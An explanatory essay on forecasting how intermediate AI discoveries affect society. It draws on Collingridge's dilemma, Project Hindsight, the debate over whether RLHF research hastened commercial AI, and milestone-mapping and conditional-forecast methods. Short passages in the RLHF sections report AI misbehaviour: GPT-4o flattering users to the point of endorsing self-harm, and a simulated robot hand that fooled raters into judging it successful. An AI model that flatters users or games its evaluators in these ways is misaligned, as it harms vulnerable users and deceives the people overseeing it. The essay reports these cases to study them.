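# Assessing the Effects on Society of Intermediate AI Research Discoveries

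## What an intermediate discovery is

An intermediate discovery is a technical advance that researchers make on the way to a larger goal, called the endpoint, and that has effects of its own whether or not anyone reaches that goal. In artificial intelligence (AI), the endpoint may be a system that matches people at most mental work, or one that carries out AI research with no human help. Researchers pursuing such goals have found ways to translate text, generate images and write computer code, and people outside the laboratories have used all of these. A downstream effect is a change in society that follows from a discovery through later development, adoption and people's responses to it.

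Assessing a discovery means estimating its downstream effects while someone can still act on the estimate. A funder choosing between two projects needs such an estimate, and so does a laboratory with an unpublished result.

### Methods, capabilities, products and milestones

The word "breakthrough" can refer to at least four things, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

A method is a way of building or training a system. The transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and tested mainly on translation, is a method. A capability is something a system can do, such as writing fluent text on almost any subject. A product is what people use. A chatbot is a product with an interface, a price and terms of use. Its makers have usually trained the underlying model further, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's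 ratings to steer the model's answers. A milestone is an observable event which shows that somebody has reached a stated capability or effect. One example would be an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks) completing research that takes a skilled person a few days.

Methods, capabilities, products and milestones do not correspond one to one. Engineers have used the transformer for images and speech as well as text, so one method can contribute to many capabilities. A method can also remain public knowledge after a company withdraws a product that uses it. And a milestone can be reached without the capability it was supposed to mark. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 blog essay from Second Thoughts, gives two cases. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, passed the bar exam although it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. The first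 published book by a computer appeared in 1984, when a publisher accepted a volume of near-nonsense because a simple program called Racter had written it. AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, but people still set milestones by what they can score, and an exam is still easier to score than a lawyer's work over a career.

### Three kinds of downstream effect

The most familiar effects come from direct use, when somebody applies the discovery to a task. For example, both clinics and fraudsters use language models to draft letters.

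A discovery can also change the pace of later research. If a model writes good code, AI researchers run more experiments in a week, and the next discovery comes sooner. The public may not notice any effect until that next discovery reaches them.

The remaining kind is a change in who holds money, power and tools when later steps arrive. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for taking this seriously by comparing imagined paths. On one path, AI transforms the economy first. Some people grow very rich, many lose their jobs, governments struggle to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in charge by the time anyone builds human-level AI. On another, AI first changes how people find information and make joint decisions. When the later systems arrive, leaders understand their situation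 far better than anyone does today, or less well if the tools mislead their users. On a third, little changes until a sudden leap, and today's institutions have to cope with the result largely as they are.

Forethought offers these paths as illustrations and assigns them no probabilities. The order in which advances arrive affects what people can do about the later ones, whether or not any of these paths comes true. People disagree about how much effort this should draw away from the endpoint.

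One discovery can have all three kinds of effect at once. A model that writes working code saves programmers time, speeds up experiments at the laboratory that built it, and earns money that the laboratory can use to outbid others for computing power. An assessor who counted only direct use would miss the effects on research and on competition for computing power.

### Why a forecast of capability is not a forecast of effects

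Forecasting a capability means estimating what a system will be able to do, and by when. This can work well when researchers have a fixed test and a series of past scores. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their AI textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Their chart could not have shown how such a program would affect professional chess, or whether the same techniques would be useful to a bank.

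A forecast of effects also needs facts about people. The effects depend on whether buyers want the product at its price, whether regulators allow it, and how competitors, workers and criminals adjust once it exists. Some of these adjustments also distort the measurements. Second Thoughts considers a test that seems realistic, which measures the share of publicly listed requests for fixes to open-source software that an AI system can complete. As soon as AI can do a kind of fix, somebody uses it to clear those requests, so only the ones AI cannot do remain, and the score stays near zero however good the systems get. Counting the workers displaced by AI has a related flaw. The count lags behind capability because employers redesign jobs around what AI still does badly, and because regulation and ordinary friction delay adoption, except where a firm deploys a system before it is ready.

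Some evidence suggests that specialists see this difference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a small group of experts in economics and forecasting to rate possible research questions from 1 to 5 for feasibility. The average question scored 3.35. Finding the most useful indicators of AI progress scored 3.89, while working out which new applications and services AI would make possible scored 2.49, close to the bottom of the list. Only eight or nine people scored each of these two questions, so this evidence is weak.

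### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of why judging a technology early is difficult. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that the harms exist or will come, and must be able to change the technology to avoid them. Early on, people can change the technology but don't know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow".

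Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but change is hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the argument as a choice between two approaches. One can try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences, which fails because the predictions are unreliable, or by reacting to the consequences as they unfold, which fails because the technology has become hard to change.

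Collingridge called this rigidity entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which identifies several other causes of rigidity. Competition narrows the options because rivals race to improve one design and stop looking at others. Experts with a stake in the favoured design shield it from criticism. Long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure also make mistakes slow and expensive to undo. The data centres that firms build to exploit a published algorithm have most of these last features, though the algorithm itself has none.

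Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless and relied on corrigibility instead. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it at little cost. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and, when they could not tell what correcting a mistake would cost, to prefer the option with low fixed costs.

Croy makes the good objection that corrigibility costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires predicting roughly how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a programme to monitor exhaust fumes. If we were completely ignorant of the consequences, we would have no reason to prefer the corrigible path to any other. Croy's answer is that ignorance is seldom complete. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, yet people could forecast its consequences much better than people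 in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car. The dilemma is less severe when consequences are easier to predict, so even a rough early assessment can be worth making.

History since 1980 also favours a mild reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of experience and finds three groups of cases in which societies coped fairly well:

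- New technologies that did harm in familiar ways. A novel engine still emits known pollutants, and regulators already know how to limit those.
- Systems such as civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers built in layer upon layer of precaution because everyone dreaded an accident.
- Risks that arose in scientific research itself. When biologists began to recombine DNA in the early 1970s, the work stopped while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

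The DNA case looks encouraging for anyone who hopes to act on an intermediate discovery, because the circumstances were unusually favourable to control. Public funders could attach conditions or withhold money, and the researchers were a small community who knew one another. The case is an imperfect guide to AI, though, because the feared harm lay in the experiments, whereas most effects of an AI discovery depend on what other people do with it afterwards. According to the article, the good outcome may also have been partly due to luck.

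### Why general-purpose technologies are harder

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across many sectors and prompts further invention in each. Many writers consider AI as a whole to be one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that particular AI techniques, even narrow ones, can also qualify. If so, the effects of a single intermediate discovery may be as hard to assess as those of AI as a whole.

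The effects of such a technology are harder to foresee because they depend on other inventions. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, gives the example of steam power. Early engines were inefficient, and their benefits appeared only once there were factories and railways. Regulators then dealt with particular problems, such as railway safety, many of which nobody could have predicted at the start. CEPA concludes that governments should likewise respond to specific harms from AI as they emerge. This advice is sound where harms build up slowly and people can repair them, but less useful where a harm spreads quickly or cannot be undone.

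The effects also depend on human behaviour, which is less predictable than chemistry. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies general capabilities with many uses as the strongest cases of Collingridge's dilemma. One of its examples is smartphones, whose effect on road safety depends on what drivers choose to do with them. Such tools are also hard to control. A rule against the tool blocks helpful uses along with harmful ones, and a rule against only the harmful use has to reach millions of individuals and may restrict freedoms they value.

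The article adds that "artificial intelligence" is one label for a loose collection of activities with very different risks, so a law written for everything under that label is likely to cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, see this variety as the central difficulty in regulating AI. They argue that foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, make it worse because each model has so many functions. According to Brookings' *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general purpose AI*, assessors therefore have to anticipate a model's uses as well as the risks of each use, and they will be guessing unless they have better information on what people do with these models.

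### The state of assessment in 2026

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries, including AI developers, academics and staff of government safety institutes, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research on AI safety. In the consensus they published in July, they call the evaluation of AI's effects on society an emerging science and say that current research greatly under-emphasises it. This work draws on academic fieldwork, companies' reports on how customers use their systems, and the analysis of incidents. The participants regard it as the most direct way to study AI's effects, but they accept that the effects are so diffuse, and so entangled with everything else, that they are hard to describe with high confidence.

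Two of the cases they cite show roughly where the field stands. Researchers who analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT found a sharp rise in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it. This was an early warning, but it came after release, from people already affected. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect how much its GPT-4o model flattered users, to the point of endorsing self-harm in some conversations. Usage data also can't show how generative AI affects people who don't use it, who number 6.8 billion by the estimate that the Singapore participants quote.

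The participants describe a dilemma about evidence similar to Collingridge's. Acting early may waste effort on measures that turn out to be useless, but waiting for clear proof means neglecting some risks altogether. They propose, in part, testing in stages, as drug developers do, with small controlled trials before wider use, so that mistakes are found while they are still easy to correct. They also suggest borrowing structured methods of risk analysis from nuclear safety and aviation, which AI developers do not yet use widely.

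Assessors rely on organised judgement for effects that nobody can observe yet. In the Delphi method, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues used for their ratings, organisers send experts repeated anonymous questionnaires and share the group's answers and reasons with them between rounds. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, written to find consequences rather than to estimate their probability. A conditional forecast gives a probability for one event on the assumption that another happens, such as the chance that firms hire fewer junior programmers within two years if an AI agent can do a week's programming unaided.

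## How a research result comes to affect society

A forecast that firms will hire fewer junior programmers once an AI agent can do a week's programming starts late in the process by which research affects society. Before that point, researchers must turn an experimental result into a method that others can reproduce, the method must yield a capability, and somebody must build a product on it. People must then adopt the product, and its use must change something directly. Finally, society responds, and the response alters the effect. A discovery can stall at any of these steps, sometimes permanently.

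### From result to direct effect

A result starts as one successful experiment, often in one laboratory, and becomes a method when other teams can reproduce it. Missing code, unpublished data or a lucky first run can delay this, and a company can delay it longer by keeping the details secret. For large models the main obstacle has been cost, which falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

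A reproducible method may not yield a useful capability until other developments make that possible. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives an example in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In mid-2017, he and a colleague tried RLHF on language models built on LSTM networks, a design older than the transformer. The prototype looked too weak to be worth scaling up. A team at OpenAI got RLHF working on language models in 2019, after building substantial infrastructure for training them.

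Turning a capability into a product usually takes more invention than its sponsors expect. The best figures come from *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), a US Defense Department study that traced the research behind twenty military systems. Development of at least three of them (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport plane) began after somebody had wrongly given assurances that the necessary science and technology were available. About 41% of the advances traced for Lance came after development had started, as did 60% of those for the Minuteman II missile. Raymond Isenson, who directed the study, blamed extrapolation, because engineers judge a proposed system by their experience of earlier ones and have to stretch that experience further for more advanced systems.

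Adoption can depend on the interface as well as on price and regulation. Starting in 2020, developers could use GPT-3 by writing programs that called it. When OpenAI put a related model behind a free chat page in November 2022, the public began using it within weeks.

Even a widely adopted tool may have little direct effect. A worker may use a chatbot every day for tasks that already took little time, which is why economists run productivity studies rather than only counting users. Harmful uses can also be frequent but have little effect, as when a criminal sends thousands of AI-written emails that nobody believes.

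### Society's response

Bernardi and colleagues set out the harmful version of this chain in five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient. Sending these emails is the use step. The initial harm occurs if an employee of an arms manufacturer is deceived and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state that uses them to copy a weapon, and people die as a result.

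Developers can act on the first two steps by training a model to refuse such requests, or by releasing it gradually and only through a service they control. Everyone else has to act further along:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company can hide its staff's contact details, and the state can punish offenders.
- Defence accepts that the emails will come and lowers the chance that they succeed, for instance by training staff and letting very few people open the sensitive files.
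- Remedy accepts that the thief gets in and limits what follows. The company might keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer can't trust what was stolen.

Bernardi and colleagues group these three under adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from a capability without changing its development or spread. They expect adaptation to matter more over time because, as costs fall, more developers will have capable models and some will leave out the safeguards. Safeguards also limit legitimate uses, since removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

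The size of a research result's effect on society, and sometimes whether the effect is good or bad, depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose at first and later fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. People who lose their jobs to AI could end up better off financially if compensation exceeded their old pay. The paper recommends choosing one use, harm or impact and working out the other steps from there. Its framework is meant for finding possible interventions and doesn't estimate the probability of any step.

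### How errors compound

Suppose an assessor puts a number on each of the five links from result to direct effect, then multiplies them. Each number could be too high or too low by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and the squares of independent errors add, so on a logarithmic scale the combined error is √5, or about 2.24, times the error in one link. The product's error factor is therefore 2^2.24, or about 4.7. If the best estimate is $100 million a year (an invented figure), the range is about $21 million to $470 million a year.

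The factor of 2 can stand for any range the assessor chooses, such as one that should contain the true value two times in three. The factor of 4.7 is then roughly the same kind of range for the product. It is much smaller than 2 to the power 5, or 32, because independent errors partly cancel.

The errors at different links are probably not independent, because someone who is too excited about a technology will probably be too optimistic at every link. If the errors in any two links have a correlation of 0.5, the overall error factor rises from 4.7 to about 15.

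One badly understood link can make the total just as uncertain. If the errors are again independent, with four links uncertain by a factor of 2 and one by a factor of 10, the total is also uncertain by a factor of about 15. Removing all the error from one of the four better-understood links would only reduce that to 13. Narrowing the worst link to a factor of 3 would reduce it to 6, so the assessor should spend the time on that link.

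A factor of 2 may not be too pessimistic for a single link. Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of a more ambitious method by the end of that year. Few people were better placed to predict these timelines, yet by his own account both were about 2.5 times too optimistic. This is one anecdote about timing, but it concerns a single step inside a single laboratory.

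These sums also assume that every link holds. If each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding (again an invented figure), the discovery has a 17% chance of having any direct effect.

### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of a discovery is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. An assessor who has estimated a discovery's effect still doesn't know this difference, because somebody else might have made the discovery soon afterwards.

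In the simplest case, a discovery starts an effect that grows for a while and then levels off at V a year. If this team had not made the discovery, another would have made it D years later, and the effect would have followed the same curve from then on. In the actual world, the total effect by some late year T is the area under the curve from year 0 to year T. In the other world, the curve has had D fewer years to run, so the total is the area from year 0 to year T − D. The difference is the area under the last D years of the curve, which is flat at V by then, so it equals D × V.

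It doesn't matter how adoption grew early on, or whether it took two years or twenty, provided that it would have followed the same course after the later discovery.

Suppose, for illustration, that the technology's effect levels off at $10 billion a year and that the discovery comes half a year earlier than it otherwise would have. The discovery's counterfactual effect is then $5 billion in total. The technology might be worth close to $200 billion over twenty years, so crediting the discovery with the whole sum would overstate its effect by a factor of about forty.

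D is the delay in the effect, which can be much shorter than the delay in the discovery. If a method is discovered two years early but nobody can use it until much larger models exist, and the discovery doesn't make those models arrive sooner, D is zero. The formula also applies only if the effect lasts. If a product would have had the same ten-year life whenever it began, the earlier discovery brings the benefits sooner but doesn't add to them.

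The formula fails when being first changes who wins or what gets built, because the two worlds then never converge. Suppose the early discovery leads to an industry worth $10 billion a year, while the later one would have led, through different firms and designs, to one worth $9 billion. After twenty years, ignoring the period of growth, the difference is $24.5 billion. The half-year lead accounts for only $4.5 billion of that, and the difference grows by another $1 billion every year. The entrenchment Collingridge described is a reason to expect such cases.

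### The path of reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF has been through every link, and its inventor and his critics have argued in unusual detail about what would have happened without it.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the central result in 2017. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a numerical reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a formula for it. The researchers showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They then trained a second model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward. Christiano wanted a basic technique for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He hoped to build on it with methods in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone.

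The 2019 language-model version led to a follow-up that looked ready for production. A separate team then applied the method to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT in 2022. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, five years after the original research result was published. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, two months after its release, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

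In 2026 training on preferences is routine. Developers combine it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and AI models now supply many of the ratings that people once gave. The side effects are also familiar. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery partly to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A similar failure was visible from the start. When OpenAI announced the 2017 result, it described a simulated robot hand that hovered between the camera and an object, which fooled raters into thinking it was grasping the object. An assessor could have predicted that systems trained on approval would learn to look good, but it would have been much harder to predict that this would one day matter to hundreds of millions of people.

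### Did the research hasten commercial AI?

Christiano defended the work in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solution, that more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients, and that people learn which plans are workable by building things.

Christiano's critics held that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. This would be a capabilities externality, an increase in general AI ability that comes as a side effect of safety research. Christiano answered that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time. He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He also expected that any delay from not developing RLHF would have shrunk,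 because people who had underestimated AI would have rushed to catch up later. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that by the launch of GPT-4 at the latest, the public would have noticed how good language models had become.

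Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they compared totals. Habryka put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was happy to accept that. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he thought this money went more directly into the most advanced systems and because he allowed for some chance of a much fiercer race. Neither had measured anything. Christiano's estimate of a few days was about the effect of his own research, which is a different question from the effect of a product launch.

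The formula helps with part of this. Habryka's $10 billion overstates the counterfactual effect if the money would have come anyway. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. If its launch would have caused the same excitement, worth $10 billion a year, then ChatGPT's earlier release added about $3 billion. Christiano made the same point when he suggested asking how much money came sooner, and how much sooner it came.

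But the formula applies to benefits as well. One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was neutral at best. He answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most science has its effect mainly in this way. He is right, but a short lead shrinks the safety benefits along with the commercial harm. The work was a net benefit only if it sped up safety research by more time than it sped up commercial use. Christiano claimed that it did, because his team did the work before it was a big deal commercially, and companies would have got to it once it was.

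He conceded that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for didn't work well on GPT-3 and began to work only on later models. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it needed. Much of the head start therefore went to waste, which he called the most compelling argument against the original work having had much impact.

The length of the commercial lead depends on how good the next-best technique was and whether anyone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if asked. He wanted examples of teams with no ties to Christiano's circle. He also pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft launched in early 2023, apparently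 without RLHF, as a sign that the alternatives weren't good enough to sell. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since earlier models without RLHF had behaved better. Sydney is only one product, so it isn't enough evidence to resolve the disagreement.

Habryka's most serious worry was that ChatGPT had drawn in more companies, and less careful ones, and had made regulation harder. The formula does not cover this. If he was right, being early changed who was in the race, which cannot be measured in weeks. Christiano thinks that fundamentals such as better models and cheaper computing decide most of what happens, and he sees Habryka as giving more weight to chance. In the terms used above, they disagree about whether the two worlds converge again. On the narrower question of timing, RLHF probably did hasten commercial AI, as the critics say, but probably by weeks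 rather than years, as Christiano says.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Tracing one technique still requires choosing where to begin. The account above starts in 2017, but if it had started decades earlier, with the invention of reinforcement learning, the credit would have gone to different people. Two American studies in the 1960s showed how much this choice can matter.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
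|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 weapon systems and other military equipment | 5 mainly civilian innovations |
| Period searched | From 1945 | Back to the 1850s |
| Main finding | Research pays off when it serves a known need | Research with no application in view provides the origins |

For Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers analyzed each system for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked. They traced each novelty back to "events", meaning a new idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events, which Isenson thought was a third to a half of what a longer search would have found. In a 1967 article in *Science*, he and his colleague Chalmers Sherwin classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% were undirected science, done to extend knowledge with no particular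 use in mind. According to the final report, 61% of the events were directed at the needs of a specific system.

This was awkward for the National Science Foundation, which exists largely to fund undirected research. It commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) from a research institute in Chicago. The study traced the events behind five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). This time about 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, the study's term for work motivated by the search for knowledge.

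The usual explanation for most of the difference between the verdicts is how far back each study looked. In the Chicago team's data, undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 70% of it was complete 20 years before, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented research, which aimed at a particular application. Isenson's teams looked back no further than 1945, so they would have missed most of the undirected work. In their data too, some undirected basic research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, while directed basic research took about nine.

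The window can't explain the whole difference, however, as a rough calculation shows. Of 100 events from TRACES, 70 would be undirected. Discarding everything more than 20 years before the innovation leaves about 21 of those, along with between 19 and all 30 of the other events, depending on how many were late development work. The undirected share falls from 70% to between 41% and 53%. With a ten-year window, closer to what the earliest of the missiles had, it falls to between 26% and 48%, still far above 0.3%.

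The rest must come from what the two studies counted. Isenson's teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they did not count anything both generations relied on, such as Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations. The Chicago team chose innovations that were new in kind and stopped counting at the moment of innovation, before most of the engineering that improves a product. Its researchers also had more freedom in classifying events. Counting events also gives each one the same weight, so the transistor counts no more than a better seal on a torpedo.

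Isenson warned readers not to take his findings as a verdict on fundamental science. He wrote that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor, however much they wanted a smaller amplifier. Both studies also worked backwards from successes, so neither could be used to estimate how often research of either kind leads nowhere. Neither study examined how much later each advance would have come without the people who made it.

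One of the Defense Department's aims for the project was an index of the value that each dollar of research had added to the weapons. Isenson's teams found over a hundred new contributions in most systems, each worth little without the others, and more than 80% of the events they documented were used in more than one system. Nobody could say how to divide the credit, and the final report lists the index as an objective "not yet" satisfied.

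## Mapping milestones and forecasting what follows from them

Project Hindsight and TRACES worked backwards from finished innovations, but an assessor of ongoing research has to work forwards and can't watch every laboratory. The assessor therefore needs to choose a few milestones whose arrival would help predict what comes later. Some researchers choose them by mapping which advances depend on which. Others ask forecasters how much reaching each milestone would change their forecasts.

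### Drawing the map

Cremer and Whittlestone set out the mapping method in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They call early warnings canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. Users of the method must first choose an event worth a warning, such as a research breakthrough or a particular harm, and the method does not help them choose it.

Experts then list milestones on the way to the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher knows where her own methods fail, even though she has no special insight into what human-level AI requires, and a psychologist can name human abilities that machines lack. The organisers turn each limitation into a milestone, so "needs too much data" becomes "learns efficiently from small amounts of data". Interviews work well for drawing up the list, and the organisers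 can check it by surveying a larger group.

Next, the experts draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. A group can give the arrow a stricter meaning, for instance that B is impossible without A. The experts may draw separate graphs and merge them after discussion, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree.

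Finally, they look for milestones that underpin many others. A canary may have many outgoing arrows, so reaching it makes much further progress possible, or it may be a bottleneck that must be passed to reach something important. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather have too many canaries than too few, because missing a real one could leave no time to prepare, while watching a useless one wastes some money.

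Their first illustration is the use of language models to manipulate elections. The organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns, including those who operate fake accounts, and ask which technical limits hold them back. One plausible answer in 2021 was that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. If so, language processing is the bottleneck, and a workshop of language-processing specialists, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would map the advances that a convincing bot needs. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that such a workshop might identify sentiment analysis, the detection of feelings and attitudes in text, as a canary. They didn't hold a workshop, so the example only describes a procedure.

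The other illustration went further. Its event was high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. Cremer had already interviewed 25 experts in computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what held machine learning back, and their answers gave 34 milestones. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, and call the map "far from definitive". It suggested three canaries:

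- Representations that keep the parts of a scene or sentence separate, so that a system can attach a symbol to each part and reuse it. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory all depended on this.
- Flexible memory, which means storing knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve and update in new situations. They expected it to unlock continual learning, among other things.
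- Reasoning about things that nobody can see in a picture, such as a person's intentions.

### Which milestones have since been passed

By October 2026 AI systems have clearly passed several of the 34 milestones. Ordinary chatbots write grammatical sentences, follow the plot of a long story and answer open questions about a photograph. GPT-3 could already write grammatically when the paper appeared. AI systems have also passed the milestone for mathematical reasoning. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reported that the research group Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems saturated because the best system solved nearly all of them.

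It is harder to judge whether other milestones have been reached. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, and developers add external memory as notes or documents that the model can search. A model with good external memory arguably has flexible memory as the experts described it. There is a weaker case that it has achieved continual learning, which they described as learning continuously as new data arrive. There is no agreed test for another milestone, "conscious perception", the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective.

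The canaries seem to have held up worse than the list. If the map was right, systems needed the new kind of representation before they could master grammar and mathematics. They have mastered both, but researchers never agreed that the canary had arrived. Large networks may have learned such representations during training, or they may manage without them. Either way, the canary gave no warning because nobody had specified what observation would count as its arrival.

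The method also needs time between the warning and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that one advance could lead very quickly to the rest, and general-purpose language models have made this more likely. A single training run can improve a model's grammar, sentiment analysis and conversation at the same time, so a regulator watching for sentiment analysis would have had little time to prepare for convincing bots.

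Cremer and Whittlestone defend imperfect maps by arguing that any researcher who chooses one project over another already relies on a private map, and that a group debating a shared one should make fewer mistakes. This is a fair argument for using maps to decide where to look, but it doesn't show that maps give timely warnings. Cremer and Whittlestone also concede that a good map of the route to advanced AI might help people build it sooner.

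### Conditional forecasts and conditional trees

An arrow on a milestone map doesn't show how much likelier the earlier event makes the later one, so an assessor also needs a conditional forecast. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports one from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

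Forecasters first need to find the right milestones to ask about. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, tested a way to do this. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and catastrophic risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Each person first gave a probability for an "ultimate question", in this case whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a given date and would change that probability a lot, usually for three successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a simple tree of events leading to the ultimate one, with a new probability at each step.

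A separate team turned rough ideas from the interviews into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how the answer would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information.

### What an answer is worth

In a hypothetical example, the milestone is that a company sells an AI agent that can run an online political campaign on its own, and the harm is that officials annul a national election because of AI-run manipulation. A forecaster gives the milestone a 30% chance. She gives the harm a 10% chance overall and a 20% chance if the milestone occurs.

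These three numbers determine the probability of the harm if the milestone doesn't occur. The harm and the milestone occur together with probability 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. That leaves 4% for the harm without the milestone. Since the milestone has a 70% chance of not occurring, the chance of harm in that case is 0.04 / 0.70, or about 5.7%. The same arithmetic can show that estimates contradict each other. If she had said 40% instead of 20%, the harm and the milestone would occur together with probability 12%, which is more than the 10% she gave for the harm overall.

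The next step is to measure her uncertainty. For an event with probability p, the standard measure is entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 bit for a coin toss and zero for a certainty. At 10% it is 0.469 bits. If the milestone occurs, her forecast rises to 20% and her uncertainty to 0.722 bits, because 20% is closer to a coin toss. If the milestone doesn't occur, her uncertainty falls to 0.316 bits. Weighting these two values by their probabilities, 30% and 70%, gives an average of 0.438 bits, so learning whether the milestone occurs reduces her uncertainty by about 0.03 bits on average.

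A question that settled the matter would remove all 0.469 bits of her uncertainty. A yes to the question about the campaign agent would double her estimate of the risk, but either answer would still leave her unsure, so on average the question would remove only 6.7% of that uncertainty.

A more dramatic milestone can be less informative. Suppose another event would raise the chance of harm from 10% to 80% but has only a 1% chance of happening. Learning whether it happens yields about 0.02 bits, because it almost certainly won't happen, and learning that it didn't would barely change the forecast. The interviewers noticed that experts tended to propose events of this kind.

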